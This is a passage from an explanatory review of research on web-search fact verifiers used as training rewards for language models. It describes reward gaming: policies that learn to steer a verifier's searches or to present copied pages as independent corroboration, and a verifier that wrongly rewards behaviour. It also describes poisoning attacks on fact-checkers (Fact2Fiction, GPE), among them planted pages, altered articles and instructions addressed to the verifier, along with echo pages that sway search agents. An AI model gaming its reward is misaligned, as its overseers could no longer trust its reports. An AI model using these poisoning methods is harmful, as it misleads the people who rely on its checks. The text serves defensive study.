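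According to its prompt, the Falsifier should not pass a candidate just because the search found no contradiction. It should also have direct support for the main conditions. This is stricter than the binary reward, which requires no support.

One question described an Indian sportsperson with a gold medal, and the Searcher proposed Joseph G. Abraham. The Falsifier found that Abraham was born after Indian independence and had won his medal in Guangzhou, which isn't a capital city. Both facts contradicted the question's conditions, so the Searcher dropped him and found the right answer, Tulsidas Balaram.

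Dou and colleagues first fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on successful examples and then used reinforcement learning. The training signal for each part of a search is

$$A = \lambda_1\frac{R_{\text{answer}}}{\sqrt{K}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{stage}} + \lambda_3 R_{\text{step}}$$

$R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, and $K$ is the number of stages in the search. $R_{\text{stage}}$ gives credit for finding an intermediate answer. $R_{\text{step}}$ comes from a language-model judge, which rates each step as harmful (0), neutral (1/3), useful (2/3) or critical (1). The judge can reward a step for disproving a candidate, and the step keeps that credit even if the final answer is wrong.

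| System | Average score on five search benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Original model, no Falsifier | 51.8 |
| Original model with Falsifier | 55.5 |
| FALCA without the Falsifier | 52.8 |
| FALCA without reinforcement learning | 60.5 |
| FALCA with only the final-answer reward | 60.1 |
| Complete FALCA | 64.7 |

The Falsifier clearly helps the trained system. The evidence that it helps the untrained one is weaker, because more than half of that system's 3.7-point gain came from a single benchmark that tests how well a system collects many facts rather than how well it rejects wrong candidates. Dou and colleagues say that FALCA reduces confirmation bias, but they infer this from accuracy and selected examples and don't measure how one-sided the searches were. Like CaRR, FALCA needs questions with known answers to compute its reward.

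### Existing bias and bias that training adds

These studies show that search can produce one-sided evidence, but not that a web-checked reward makes the evidence more one-sided. Xiao and Yu tested finished models, Bakke and Heggelund changed only the prompts, and the audit didn't train its agents' models. Dou and colleagues did train an agent, but they trained it to look for contrary evidence and didn't compare the balance of its evidence before and after training.

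Training could plausibly strengthen the bias through wording alone, much as it can teach a policy to cite selectively. If eight rollouts state the same false claim in different words, and each search has an independent 10% chance of missing the only passage that contradicts it, there is a 57% chance that at least one search misses the passage. Training would then favor the wording that led to that search. The effect would be much smaller if many passages contradicted the claim, and the stable verdicts in Bakke and Heggelund's study suggest that changing the retrieved documents often doesn't change the outcome.

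A developer could test this by saving several versions of the policy during training and having another model restate their claims in neutral words. The verifier would then search the same stored collection with both wordings. If false claims from later versions passed more often than their neutral restatements, and this gap grew during training, the policy would have learned to steer the search. For a policy with its own search tool, the developer could compare the average evidence scores of the documents each version opened. The developer should leave these averages uncorrected, because a correction like the audit's would remove the difference the test is meant to find.

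## Pages planted for the verifier to find

Even a balanced search can return false evidence if somebody has planted false pages among those it searches. For a planted page to change a verdict, the search engine has to index it, the search has to return it for the claim, and the verifier has to favor it over the other pages. If these steps succeed with probabilities of, say, 80%, 30% and 40%, the page changes the verdict about 10% of the time. Most experiments skip the first step because researchers put their text straight into a stored collection.

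### Getting indexed

Indexing is probably the easiest condition to meet. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, had about 150 sites when NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported on it in March 2025. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing their own. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* puts the network's output at more than 3.6 million articles a year. It also reports that the German broadcaster NDR found over 800,000 articles published over three years on the German-language site alone.

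An attacker may not need their own website. The stored pages in AVeriTeC, the collection of real claims whose labels include one for cherry-picking, come from 397,491 sources, including platforms where users can post.

But publishing pages in bulk doesn't guarantee that a search will return them. In NDR's test, chatbots cited the Pravda network for only 2 of 30 queries.

### Getting retrieved

In *Fact2Fiction*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked two fact-checking systems, DEFAME and InFact, which use language models to break a claim into smaller checks and search separately for each. They used AVeriTeC claims with an average of 823 genuine pieces of evidence each, and every search returned the five closest matches. They compared their attack with PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack designed for systems that search once with the whole question or claim.

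An attack succeeded if it changed the verdict from supported to refuted or vice versa. The researchers counted only claims that each system had judged correctly before the attack, 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact.

| Planted items per claim | PoisonedRAG on DEFAME (%) | Fact2Fiction on DEFAME (%) | PoisonedRAG on InFact (%) | Fact2Fiction on InFact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 (1% of the genuine items) | 33.5 | 42.4 | 35.8 | 46.0 |
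| About 16 (2%) | 40.9 | 52.0 | 43.1 | 54.5 |
| About 33 (4%) | 45.0 | 58.4 | 42.3 | 56.6 |
| About 66 (8%) | 42.4 | 63.6 | 45.3 | 59.9 |

Fact2Fiction's advantage ranges from 8.9 to 21.2 percentage points. It does better partly because it plants evidence for each of the smaller questions. It also exploits the explanations the checkers give with their verdicts, which raised its success rate by up to 12.4 points.

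Breaking up the claim gave some protection against PoisonedRAG, the older attack. With the largest budget in the table, the attack reversed 57.4% of verdicts in a simple system that searched with the whole claim, compared with 42.4% and 45.3% in the two systems that broke the claim up.

Getting planted items retrieved is also not enough to reverse a verdict. With the smallest budget, planted items made up about 65% of what DEFAME retrieved under either attack, but Fact2Fiction's reversal rate was 8.9 percentage points higher than the other attack's. On InFact, Fact2Fiction reversed 46% of the verdicts even though only a quarter of the retrieved items were planted.

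Some rewards would be easier to fool than these figures suggest. Under the binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues, a false claim passes unless something contradicts it, so an attacker only has to turn "refuted" into "not enough evidence". With the smallest budget, Fact2Fiction caused some kind of wrong verdict on 55.8% of claims for DEFAME and 65.3% for InFact. These figures also include true claims, so they are only a rough guide. The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, for both the attacks and the fact-checkers.

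### Being believed

The GPE benchmark (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether verifiers believe planted documents, separately from whether they find them in a search. Verifiers received three documents about each of 638 claims, with none, one, two or all three replaced by planted ones. One of the four kinds of planted document contained instructions to ignore other evidence. Verifiers chose from six labels, five grades from "true" to "false" plus "uncertain", and only an exact match with the correct label counted.

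The table averages the published accuracy over four verification methods and two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4.

| Kind of planted document | None planted (%) | One of three (%) | Two of three (%) | All three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent invented articles | 50.8 | 38.0 | 28.2 | 11.6 |
| False documents in the style of PoisonedRAG | 50.8 | 32.3 | 28.3 | 12.2 |
| Real articles with key facts changed | 50.8 | 28.2 | 20.6 | 9.2 |
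| Instructions to the verifier | 50.8 | 41.5 | 32.6 | 14.6 |

Changing key facts in real articles did the most damage. The score of DeepSeek's simplest method fell from 84.4 to 67.4 when one of the three documents was an altered article. That score gives partial credit for near misses, so the losses aren't just slips to a neighboring label.

One of the methods, SAFE, splits text into single facts and checks each one, much as the Meta reward does. With GPT-5.4, its accuracy fell from 49.2% to 16.8% after one altered article, while the accuracy of a single overall judgment fell from 50.2% to 38.7%. Breaking up the claim did help against PoisonedRAG in the Fact2Fiction result. There, separate searches could keep some planted pages out of the evidence set, whereas GPE gives every method the same documents.

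The verifiers still got some claims right when all three documents were planted. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to information the models retained from training. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) similarly found that verifiers often keep their verdict after the supporting evidence is removed. The paper proposes training them to depend more on the evidence, which makes verdicts easier to trace to a source but could also make verifiers easier to mislead with planted pages. Information retained from training probably protects verifiers from such pages more on well-known facts than on recent events or obscure subjects.

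### How much the source matters

Early tests suggested that models paid little attention to signs of reliability. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models such as LLaMA-2 and GPT-4 a disputed question with two real web passages, one supporting "yes" and one supporting "no". They measured how often the models' answers agreed with each passage. Making a passage more obviously relevant to the question made the models more likely to agree with it, while adding scientific references or a more neutral tone had little effect or made it less convincing. The models didn't receive the web addresses, so the experiment tested how they judged the text, not the publisher.

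Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the publisher directly. They gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people and things, first without sources and then with a fictional source for each fact. They measured source preference as

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{without sources})$$

where $P(A)$ is the probability that the model chooses fact A. If a newspaper backs A, an individual backs B, and the probability of A rises from 50% to 65%, the preference for the newspaper is +0.15. Overall, the models ranked governments first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. They also preferred newspapers with higher stated circulation and accounts with more followers.

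These preferences would help a verifier discount an anonymous post, but the models were given only source names and descriptions, so a planted site with a newspaper-like name might get the same benefit as a real newspaper. Schuster and colleagues also found that repetition by less credible sources can reverse the preferences. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a benchmark of how models use source cues, cautions that sensitivity to a cue doesn't guarantee trustworthy judgment.

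A developer can measure how far one source pulls a verifier away from the rest. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) uses an index for numerical estimates,

$$SPI = \frac{\hat y - c}{a - c}$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's estimate, $a$ is the figure from the source under test and $c$ is the average of the other sources. If the others average 100, a planted page gives 200 and the model answers 125, the index is 0.25. A value of 1 means that the model simply adopted the planted figure.

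Many fact-checking systems don't assess their sources. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) points out that factuality tests typically treat every retrieved page as equally reliable, so an answer can match its evidence perfectly while relying on a disinformation site. One remedy is to look up human ratings of each publisher and use the top-ranked credible source, as the checker in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) does. Another, described in *Attacks by Content* (2025), is to run a second search for evidence about the source itself. Ratings are harder to apply to new sites, and a good rating for a platform doesn't make every user's post on it reliable. A second search could also return planted pages written to make the source look reliable.

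*ConflictScore* (2026) added a step in which a model assessed the trustworthiness of retrieved documents, but its score on TruthfulQA rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions rather than planted pages, so the step might help more against a deliberate attack.

### Who plants pages

The best-documented cases of planted pages come from pro-Russian influence networks. NewsGuard concluded that the Pravda network tries to influence what chatbots retrieve rather than to reach human readers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

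In July 2026, the British think tank Demos published a test of another Russian source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation, which Wagner mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded in 2021, is under EU and US sanctions. Demos asked five models about 50 of the foundation's narratives in English, French and German. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports that Demos analysed 3,000 answers. According to Lasi.lv's *Mākslīgā intelekta čatboti citē Kremļa propagandu*, 16.6% of the answers used the foundation's material in a way that could spread it, such as repeating it uncritically. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without disclosing the sanctioned source, and 52% rejected the claims. OpenAI replied that its model in the test was no longer in use and had been available only to developers.

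Some doubtful pages in chatbots' answers are not planted. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (September 2026), for example, reported on a Reporters Without Borders study about openly state-run media.

Companies have a commercial reason to influence the same systems. Generative engine optimization means adapting web content so that AI systems are more likely to retrieve and cite it. It can be harmless, as when a manufacturer makes an accurate product page easier to find. But a seller's page may be the only evidence about an award the seller claims to have won, as in the earlier example of small companies. Carl Miller of Demos told reporters that hostile groups could use the skills optimization firms are developing, though he said he wasn't accusing the firms of information warfare.

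### Deliberate seeding or a lack of other pages

Researchers disagree about why chatbots repeat false claims from the Pravda network. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, argues that the network publishes propaganda so that language models will reproduce it, a practice called "LLM grooming" (*Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). NewsGuard tested ten chatbots and reported that they repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

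Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from two locations, in four separate sessions each, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claims, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited a Pravda site treated the claims as false, unverified or disputed.

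The citations came mainly from Copilot, in response to very specific prompts that closely matched Pravda stories. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the citations to data voids, which are subjects with few reliable pages. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for not separating answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. A small informal test described by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) also found no Pravda links.

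An article in Lawfare attributes some failures to laundered stories that spread into search results and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots.

I think the two explanations are compatible. A newly invented story has no pages debunking it, so whoever invents it also creates a data void. Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial. Their main test can't rule out deliberate seeding, because a network that plants specific stories would also get most of its citations on specific questions. But their results count against the idea that seeding has corrupted chatbots' answers generally.

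A verifier could be more exposed than a chatbot in one respect, because it searches for single, specific claims. But a policy answering ordinary prompts would seldom claim anything about secret laboratories in Armenia, so most of the verifier's searches would not turn up such a story.

### When the target is a reward

A chatbot that relies on a planted page gives a wrong answer only while its search returns that page. If a planted page raises the reward for a false claim during training, the update can make the policy more likely to repeat the claim later, even when it answers from memory. Deleting the page wouldn't reverse this. The developer would have to notice the error and retrain the policy.

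No one appears to have published an experiment that plants web pages for a fact-checking verifier to find during training, so this step is an inference. Related theoretical work includes *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026), which analyzes attacks on rewards in a simplified mathematical model of decision-making. The more relevant evidence comes from Arunkumar and colleagues, whose policies learned behavior that a faulty verifier wrongly rewarded.

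Group-relative training also limits the attack, because a planted page has an effect only when some rollouts in a group make the claim and others don't. If a policy answers from memory and makes the claim in 0.1% of rollouts, 0.8% of eight-rollout groups contain it. If the policy makes the claim in 10% of rollouts, 57% of groups do. A planted page would therefore be better at strengthening a mistake the policy already makes than at teaching it a new one.

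Giving the policy a search tool removes much of this protection. The policy can read the planted page, repeat its claim, and get credit when the verifier finds the same page. Training could also teach the policy to rely on similar sites for other questions.

An attacker could also suppress a true claim. Suppose six of eight rollouts include a true fact, two omit it, and the verifier accepts a planted page that contradicts it. Under the binary reward, the six get 0, and the two get 1 if the verifier finds no errors in them. The advantages are then about −0.58 and +1.73, so the policy learns to omit the fact.

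An attacker has to plant pages on subjects that come up in training. Suppose training uses 10,000 prompts and one prompt in 100,000 leads to the planted claim. The chance of even one match is then about 10%. If one prompt in 1,000 touches on a broader subject, such as a war, about ten would match. An influence network that publishes on a whole war could therefore affect training by accident, without knowing any of the prompts. An attacker can also find some prompts easily, because developers often take them from public collections such as WildChat.

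Outsiders usually don't know when the verifier searches or when the developer saves a stored collection, which makes planted pages harder to time. They also can't normally question a verifier that runs only inside training, so they couldn't use its explanations the way Fact2Fiction used those of the checkers it attacked. That protection is weaker if the developer offers the same verifier as a public product.

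### Defenses that compare retrieved passages

Several defenses try to limit the influence of bad passages after the search has retrieved them. RobustRAG, by Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. This keeps a planted passage from affecting how the model reads the others, but the method works only if planted passages are a small enough share of the total.

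The Fact2Fiction results give a rough idea of when a majority vote among retrieved passages can withstand planted text. With about eight planted items per claim, planted text made up 25.4% of what InFact retrieved, and a majority vote could often survive that. On DEFAME the share was 64.8%, so the planted passages would usually win the vote. With about 66 planted items per claim, the share on InFact rose to 82.7%, so they would usually win there too. Getting a separate answer from each passage also doesn't work well when a claim needs facts from two pages.

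TrustRAG, by Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), first looks for groups of unusually similar retrieved passages and removes them as suspicious. It then uses the model's own knowledge to help resolve conflicts. The filtering step was tested by He and colleagues against attacks with about eight planted items per claim.

| Verdicts reversed (%) | DEFAME, no filter | DEFAME, filter | InFact, no filter | InFact, filter |
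|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 33.5 | 10.0 | 35.8 | 13.9 |
| Fact2Fiction | 42.4 | 26.0 | 46.0 | 26.6 |

The filter helps, but it relies on planted passages resembling each other more than genuine ones do. Fact2Fiction's passages are more varied, probably because they address different questions. A single planted page would also be hard to catch this way, and the filter might remove genuine pages that report the same event in similar words. Two other defenses in the same study did little. Rewording the claim before checking it lowered Fact2Fiction's success rate by only 3.0 points on DEFAME and 6.6 on InFact, and a test for unnatural language couldn't reliably separate planted from genuine text.

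MADAM-RAG, by Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), gives each document to a separate model and has the models debate before another one combines their answers. The debate could expose a weak source, but only if the models recognize which document is wrong. GPE didn't test MADAM-RAG, but it did test RAFTS, which builds arguments for and against a claim and then has a judge decide. When one of three articles was altered, RAFTS's accuracy fell from 49.8% to 31.5% on DeepSeek and from 51.7% to 9.2% on GPT-5.4. Arguing both sides therefore doesn't guarantee protection, though MADAM-RAG is a different method and might do better.

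More searching doesn't necessarily help. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) studied a compromised search component, which is a stronger attack than planting pages. The agents searched for about one extra round but still gave much worse answers. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) criticizes existing filters and aggregation methods for having no real way to respond to attackers who adapt.

Unlike a chatbot, a developer training a policy can discard a prompt if the evidence for it looks suspicious, so the policy doesn't learn from it. A stricter version of Chen, Asai and colleagues' three-page minimum could require pages from several publishers with a known record. But an attacker could exploit such a rule by planting enough pages to get prompts on a subject discarded.

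## Copies counted as independent evidence

Several of the defenses above count how many retrieved passages agree, which helps only if the passages come from independent sources. If one website publishes a wrong date and seven others copy it, a search may return eight pages with that date, all based on one source. This can happen without anyone planting evidence, because news outlets often reprint one another's stories.

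Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9, and each independent page that asserts it doubles the odds. After $k$ independent pages, the odds of truth are

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 2^k$$

A pure copy does not increase $k$. A verifier that counts eight copies as eight independent sources gets odds of 256 to 9, when the correct odds are 2 to 9.

| Pages that make the claim | Probability if the verifier treats them as independent | Probability if all but one are copies |
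|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 47% | 18% |
| 8 | 97% | 18% |

A copy is slightly stronger evidence if whoever made it checked the claim first. If each of the seven copies multiplied the odds by 1.1, the probability would be 30%, still far below 97%.

### How common copies are

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and many articles' near-copies were missing from it. An AI assistant labeled the causes of 150 sampled matches, and two of the researchers partly checked the labels. The most common causes of copying were news agency stories (52 pairs), outlets with the same owner (40) and licensed content (22). Another 27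 pairs were false matches caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages.

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's AI search assistant, Yuanbao, that had all passed a correctness check. Of these, 33.2% cited several web addresses that traced back to the same original source.

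### How language-model judges react to copies

Metales and colleagues also tested whether copies persuade language models that judge claims. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people and presented each one in reports from invented news outlets. The judges almost never accepted a claim without a report. The table gives the percentage of the false claims that each judge accepted.

| Judge | One report | Three identical copies | Ten identical copies | Three reports in different words | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
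|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6 | 71 | 44 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 (14B) | 21 | 90 | 50 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 85 | 100 | 0 |

The two smaller models treated copies as confirmation, and the note about the shared source made no significant difference. Part of the effect came from the outlet names. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded too strongly to the note. It accepted 64% of claims from a single unlabeled report but none from three labeled copies, and it also rejected true claims with the same label.

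Even with an "unsure" option, phi4 accepted 33% of the false claims after one report and 96% after three copies. A verifier with an "inconclusive" verdict could therefore still count copies as proof.

The smaller judge models accepted fewer claims with ten identical copies than with three, and prompt length didn't explain the drop for phi4. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that most models strongly discount exact repetition. Reworded copies may therefore be more dangerous than identical ones for some models, as they were for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

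### Echoes in a search agent's results

These judges were given their evidence, whereas *ECHOSPEC* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) studied search agents, which are policies that run their own searches. It used 1,114 questions that each require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The agent could search 21 million Wikipedia passages up to four times and received three passages per search.

The researchers then added one, three or eight echoes to the collection. Each echo was a short paraphrased passage that stated a false answer without support. The primary source, which contained the right answer, stayed in place. The researchers measured *deference*, the share of questions on which the agent answered correctly without the echoes but switched to the false answer with them.

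Eight echoes overturned 58% to 73% of the previously correct answers across five untrained models and seven published search agents. A 32-billion-parameter model deferred about as often as a 7-billion-parameter one. Search-R1, an agent trained with a reward for matching the known answer exactly, deferred 46% of the time with one echo and 69% with eight, compared with 42% and 59% for the model it was built from.

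Exact-match training doesn't always have this effect. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B the same way, its deference to eight echoes fell slightly, from 70% to 67%. The percentages also cover only a minority of questions, because the main agents answered only 17% to 26% correctly without echoes.

A single echo, which leaves nothing to double-count, already overturned 29% to 48% of correct answers in the main comparison. *DRNOISE* (2026) studied this simpler case by adding one plausible document with a wrong answer. It found that agents often failed to gather and use the underlying records when a document offered a direct answer.

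### Where the search fails

Yang and colleagues then separated the rollouts that retrieved the primary source from those that didn't. The table gives the range for three agents, on questions they had answered correctly without echoes.

| | One echo | Eight echoes |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that retrieved the primary source | 53–72% | 20–31% |
| Deference when they retrieved it | 27–39% | 25–34% |
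| Deference when they didn't | 52–66% | 70–85% |

Agents that retrieved the primary source were no more likely to follow eight echoes than one, so they weren't simply counting pages. The echoes did harm mainly by taking up the top search results. With three results per search, eight echoes can fill all the results of the first two searches and two of the three in the next. They also made agents stop searching sooner, adding to the stopping biases described earlier. Search-R1's average number of searches fell from 2.49 to 1.89.

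One question asked when the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business. The right answer is 1887, and the eight echoes gave 1890. Search-R1 searched once, received three echoes and answered 1890. An agent with the training described below found that Flannery had worked for William Randolph Hearst, searched for Hearst, and found the right year in the article about him.

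The comparison in the table isn't a controlled experiment, because agents may find the primary source more often on easier questions. Another test by Yang and colleagues suggests that finding it only partly solves the problem. They forced Search-R1 to search at least three times and hid passages it had already received. With eight echoes, it found the primary source on 29.5% of all questions, up from 14.0% with hiding alone, but deference fell only from 64% to 56%.

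Some of the extra searches didn't help because they looked up the false answer by name. When echoes credited a song to Tim Hanseroth instead of his twin brother Phil, Search-R1's second search was "Tim Hanseroth". The results showed that he did write songs for the singer, and Search-R1 gave his name as the answer.

### How exact-match training removes abstention

An exact-match reward gives 0 both for a wrong answer and for declining to answer, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward than declining.

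Yang and colleagues tested this by deleting the primary source and any related passages that gave the answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions. After 100 steps of exact-match training, it abstained on 3% to 14%, depending on the run.

The original 47% is less impressive than it looks, because the models abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the primary source was missing than when it was available. Most of what training removed was therefore a general tendency to abstain. A model without that tendency has to answer even when it finds only copies, and the easiest answer to give is the one they repeat.

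### Training on altered collections

In response, Yang and colleagues developed a training method called EchoSpec. It changes the collection in five ways, and the right response to each change is known.

| Change to the collection | Right response |
|---|---|
| Add paraphrases of the primary source | The original answer |
| Add echoes of a false answer | The original answer |
| Add echoes of the true answer | The original answer |
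| Edit the primary source to give a different answer | The edited answer |
| Delete the primary source | Abstain |

The true and false echoes have the same wording except for the answer, so the policy can't succeed by rejecting a certain writing style or whatever many pages repeat.

Training had two stages because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that some rollouts already show, and untrained agents rarely searched past the echoes. In the first stage, a 32-billion-parameter model produced example searches using a note that named the articles leading to the answer. The researchers kept 3,582 successful examples, removed the note, and fine-tuned the smaller policy on them.

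The second stage uses a reward with a penalty $\lambda$ for wrong answers:

- +1 for a right answer if the policy retrieved the primary source, or for abstaining when the source is missing
- 0.25 for a right answer if the policy didn't retrieve the primary source
- 0 for abstaining when the collection does contain the answer
- $-\lambda$ for anything else, such as a wrong answer

Suppose the policy has retrieved the primary source and its answer has probability $p$ of being right. Answering earns $p - (1-p)\lambda$ on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better when

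$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Yang and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.1$, so the policy should answer only when its chance of being right is above $0.1/1.1$, or about 9%. An answer with a 20% chance of being right earns $0.2 - 0.08 = 0.12$ on average, so the policy should give it. At 5%, the average is $0.05 - 0.095 = -0.045$, and the policy should abstain. If the policy hasn't retrieved the primary source, a right answer earns only 0.25 and the threshold rises to $0.1/0.35$, or 29%.

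These thresholds are lenient. A developer who wanted answers only at 90% confidence would need $\lambda = 9$. The rule also assumes that the collection contains the answer. If the source might be missing, abstaining could earn 1, which raises the threshold further.

Group-relative training usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the effect of the penalty's size. If two of six rollouts abstain and four are wrong, the abstentions get an advantage of +1.41 and the wrong answers −0.71, whether $\lambda$ is 0.1 or 10. When the researchers tried dividing this way, the policy soon abstained on 61% to 79% of answerable questions. EchoSpec therefore only subtracts the group average. It also gives a bonus of up to 0.45 for retrieving the primary source and the articles that lead to it. The bonus doesn't affect the threshold because it is the same whether the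 policy answers or abstains.

### What the training achieved

All figures in the table are percentages for Qwen2.5-7B. The columns for finding the primary source and for right answers cover all questions, including those the agent couldn't answer without echoes.

| Training | Deference, one echo | Deference, eight echoes | Found the primary source, eight echoes | Right answers, eight echoes | Abstained when the source was missing |
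|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 58.8 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 49.2 |
| Exact-match reward | 35.2 | 67.7 | 15.9 | 8.1 | 1.4 |
| Example searches only | 20.8 | 47.2 | 21.0 | 13.9 | 33.1 |
| New reward only | 45.4 | 69.4 | 9.4 | 5.2 | 32.5 |
| Both stages | 14.3 | 28.9 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 37.6 |
| Both stages, with $\lambda = 0$ | 12.9 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 19.5 | 20.6 |

Full training lowered the rate of deferring to eight echoes to 29%, and to 30–31% in two other models. The new reward didn't help by itself, because the policy first had to learn from the examples how to search past the echoes. Removing the penalty for wrong answers barely changed deference but nearly halved abstention. The penalty therefore seems mainly to affect whether the policy declines to answer, while the rest of the training makes it search better.

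Much of the problem remains after training. With eight echoes, the trained policy still missed the primary source about three-quarters of the time, and its accuracy was 16.7%, down from 27.3% without echoes. It abstained on 37.6% of questions with a missing source but also on 27.8% with an intact one, so it often couldn't tell the two apart. Its deference rate was 19% when the same model wrote the training and test echoes, and 39% when a different model wrote the test echoes.

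The method also needs questions with known answers and known sources. Rewarding the policy for following an edited primary source teaches it to read carefully, but doesn't protect it if the primary source is false. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the live web also has changing rankings, manipulated search results and compromised sources.

### Grouping copies by origin

A verifier could instead group the copies and count each group once. Yang and colleagues report that *Evidence Laundering* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on research agents without training them. The agents treated paraphrased copies of a false claim as independent support, but a provenance check that merged pages with the same underlying structure reduced the effect.

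Yang and colleagues retested the check on an untrained Qwen2.5-7B with their own echoes, which share no template. The model deferred to eight echoes 59.4% of the time with the check and 58.8% without it. This result shows how much the check depends on copies having a similar structure, but it doesn't contradict the earlier study.

Metales and colleagues measured more precisely which copies can be grouped. Their text-matching program compares sequences of five words. It recognized 92% of reprints with light edits, but none of the 600 articles that three language models had rewritten. They therefore added a test based on names, dates, numbers and quotations. If $E(o)$ is the set of such items in an earlier report and $E(r)$ is the set in a later one, the later report's novelty is

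$$N = \frac{|E(r) \setminus E(o)|}{|E(r)|}$$

The test treats a report as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4. For example, a report with ten items, eight of which appear in the earlier report, has a novelty of 0.2. The test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports.

The researchers then inserted true and false claims into real news articles and gave phi4 either all the reports of a claim or only the earliest one from each group.

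| How the false claim spread | Accepted with all reports (%) | Accepted with one report per group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57 | 9 |
| Rewrites by a language model | 67 | 14 |
| Rewrites with invented details | 67 | 34 |
| Two sources that agreed on the same lie | 62 | 61 |

The figure for reprints is probably too good, because the researchers had used the same text-matching program to find those reprints. Grouping lowered phi4's acceptance of true claims only from 51% to 49%. It lowered Llama 3.2's from 34% to 24%, because repetition had also been persuading that model to accept true claims.

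Grouping fails when an attacker adds invented names and figures, as in the third row, or arranges for separate sources to publish the same false claim. Journalists also usually add material of their own when they rewrite an agency story, and the novelty test identified only 17% of such articles. Even one missed copy can look like a second source. If a program has an independent 92% chance of catching each copy, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is $1 - 0.92^{10}$, or 57%. In practice, the misses tended to cluster in a few sets of rewrites, which reduced the problem.

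The test also ignores what a report asserts. Metales and colleagues point out that two reports can contain the same names and numbers even though one says "the minister confirmed" and the other says "the minister denied". A verifier that kept only the earliest report in each group could discard a correction and keep the error.

Even a complete record of who copied whom wouldn't establish whether documents are independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) notes that two documents with separate recorded origins can still depend on an unrecorded common source, and that anyone who benefits from seeming independent has a reason to falsify the record.

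Removing copies also doesn't retrieve the page they displaced. TrustRAG, the filter that removes clusters of similar passages, cut the untrained Qwen model's deference to eight echoes from 58.8% to 22.8%, but right answers rose only from 5.5% to 9.4%. On the Flannery question, it removed the echoes and left the model with no passage about when Hearst entered publishing, so the model abstained. Combining the filter with EchoSpec lowered deference to 12.8% and raised right answers to 19.0%.

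### A reward for independent sources

Zhao and colleagues built a check for independent origins into a reward. Their reward model reads the question, the retrieved pages and the answer, then applies up to six checks in order. The first three test whether a central claim has a relevant citation, whether at least two cited sources support it, and whether those sources have independent origins. Later checks cover how the answer handles disagreement. The label $y$ is the number of the first failed check, or 7 if the answer passes them all, and the reward is $(y-1)/6$.

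An answer that cites the same agency story three times fails the third check and earns 0.33. With a second independent source and a suitably worded conclusion, it could earn 1. When Zhao and colleagues used this reward to train an 8-billion-parameter policy on fixed search results, the policy's average label, assigned by a separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rose from 2.83 to 4.19.

The reward doesn't measure truth, and a true claim supported by only one page can earn at most 0.17. The reward also gives the policy a reason to present copies as independent. Zhao and colleagues describe a way to look for this. If all the support in the retrieved pages comes from one origin, no honest answer can get a label above 3, so a higher label means either the judge made a mistake or the policy has learned to pass off copies as corroboration.

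### From search agents to verifiers

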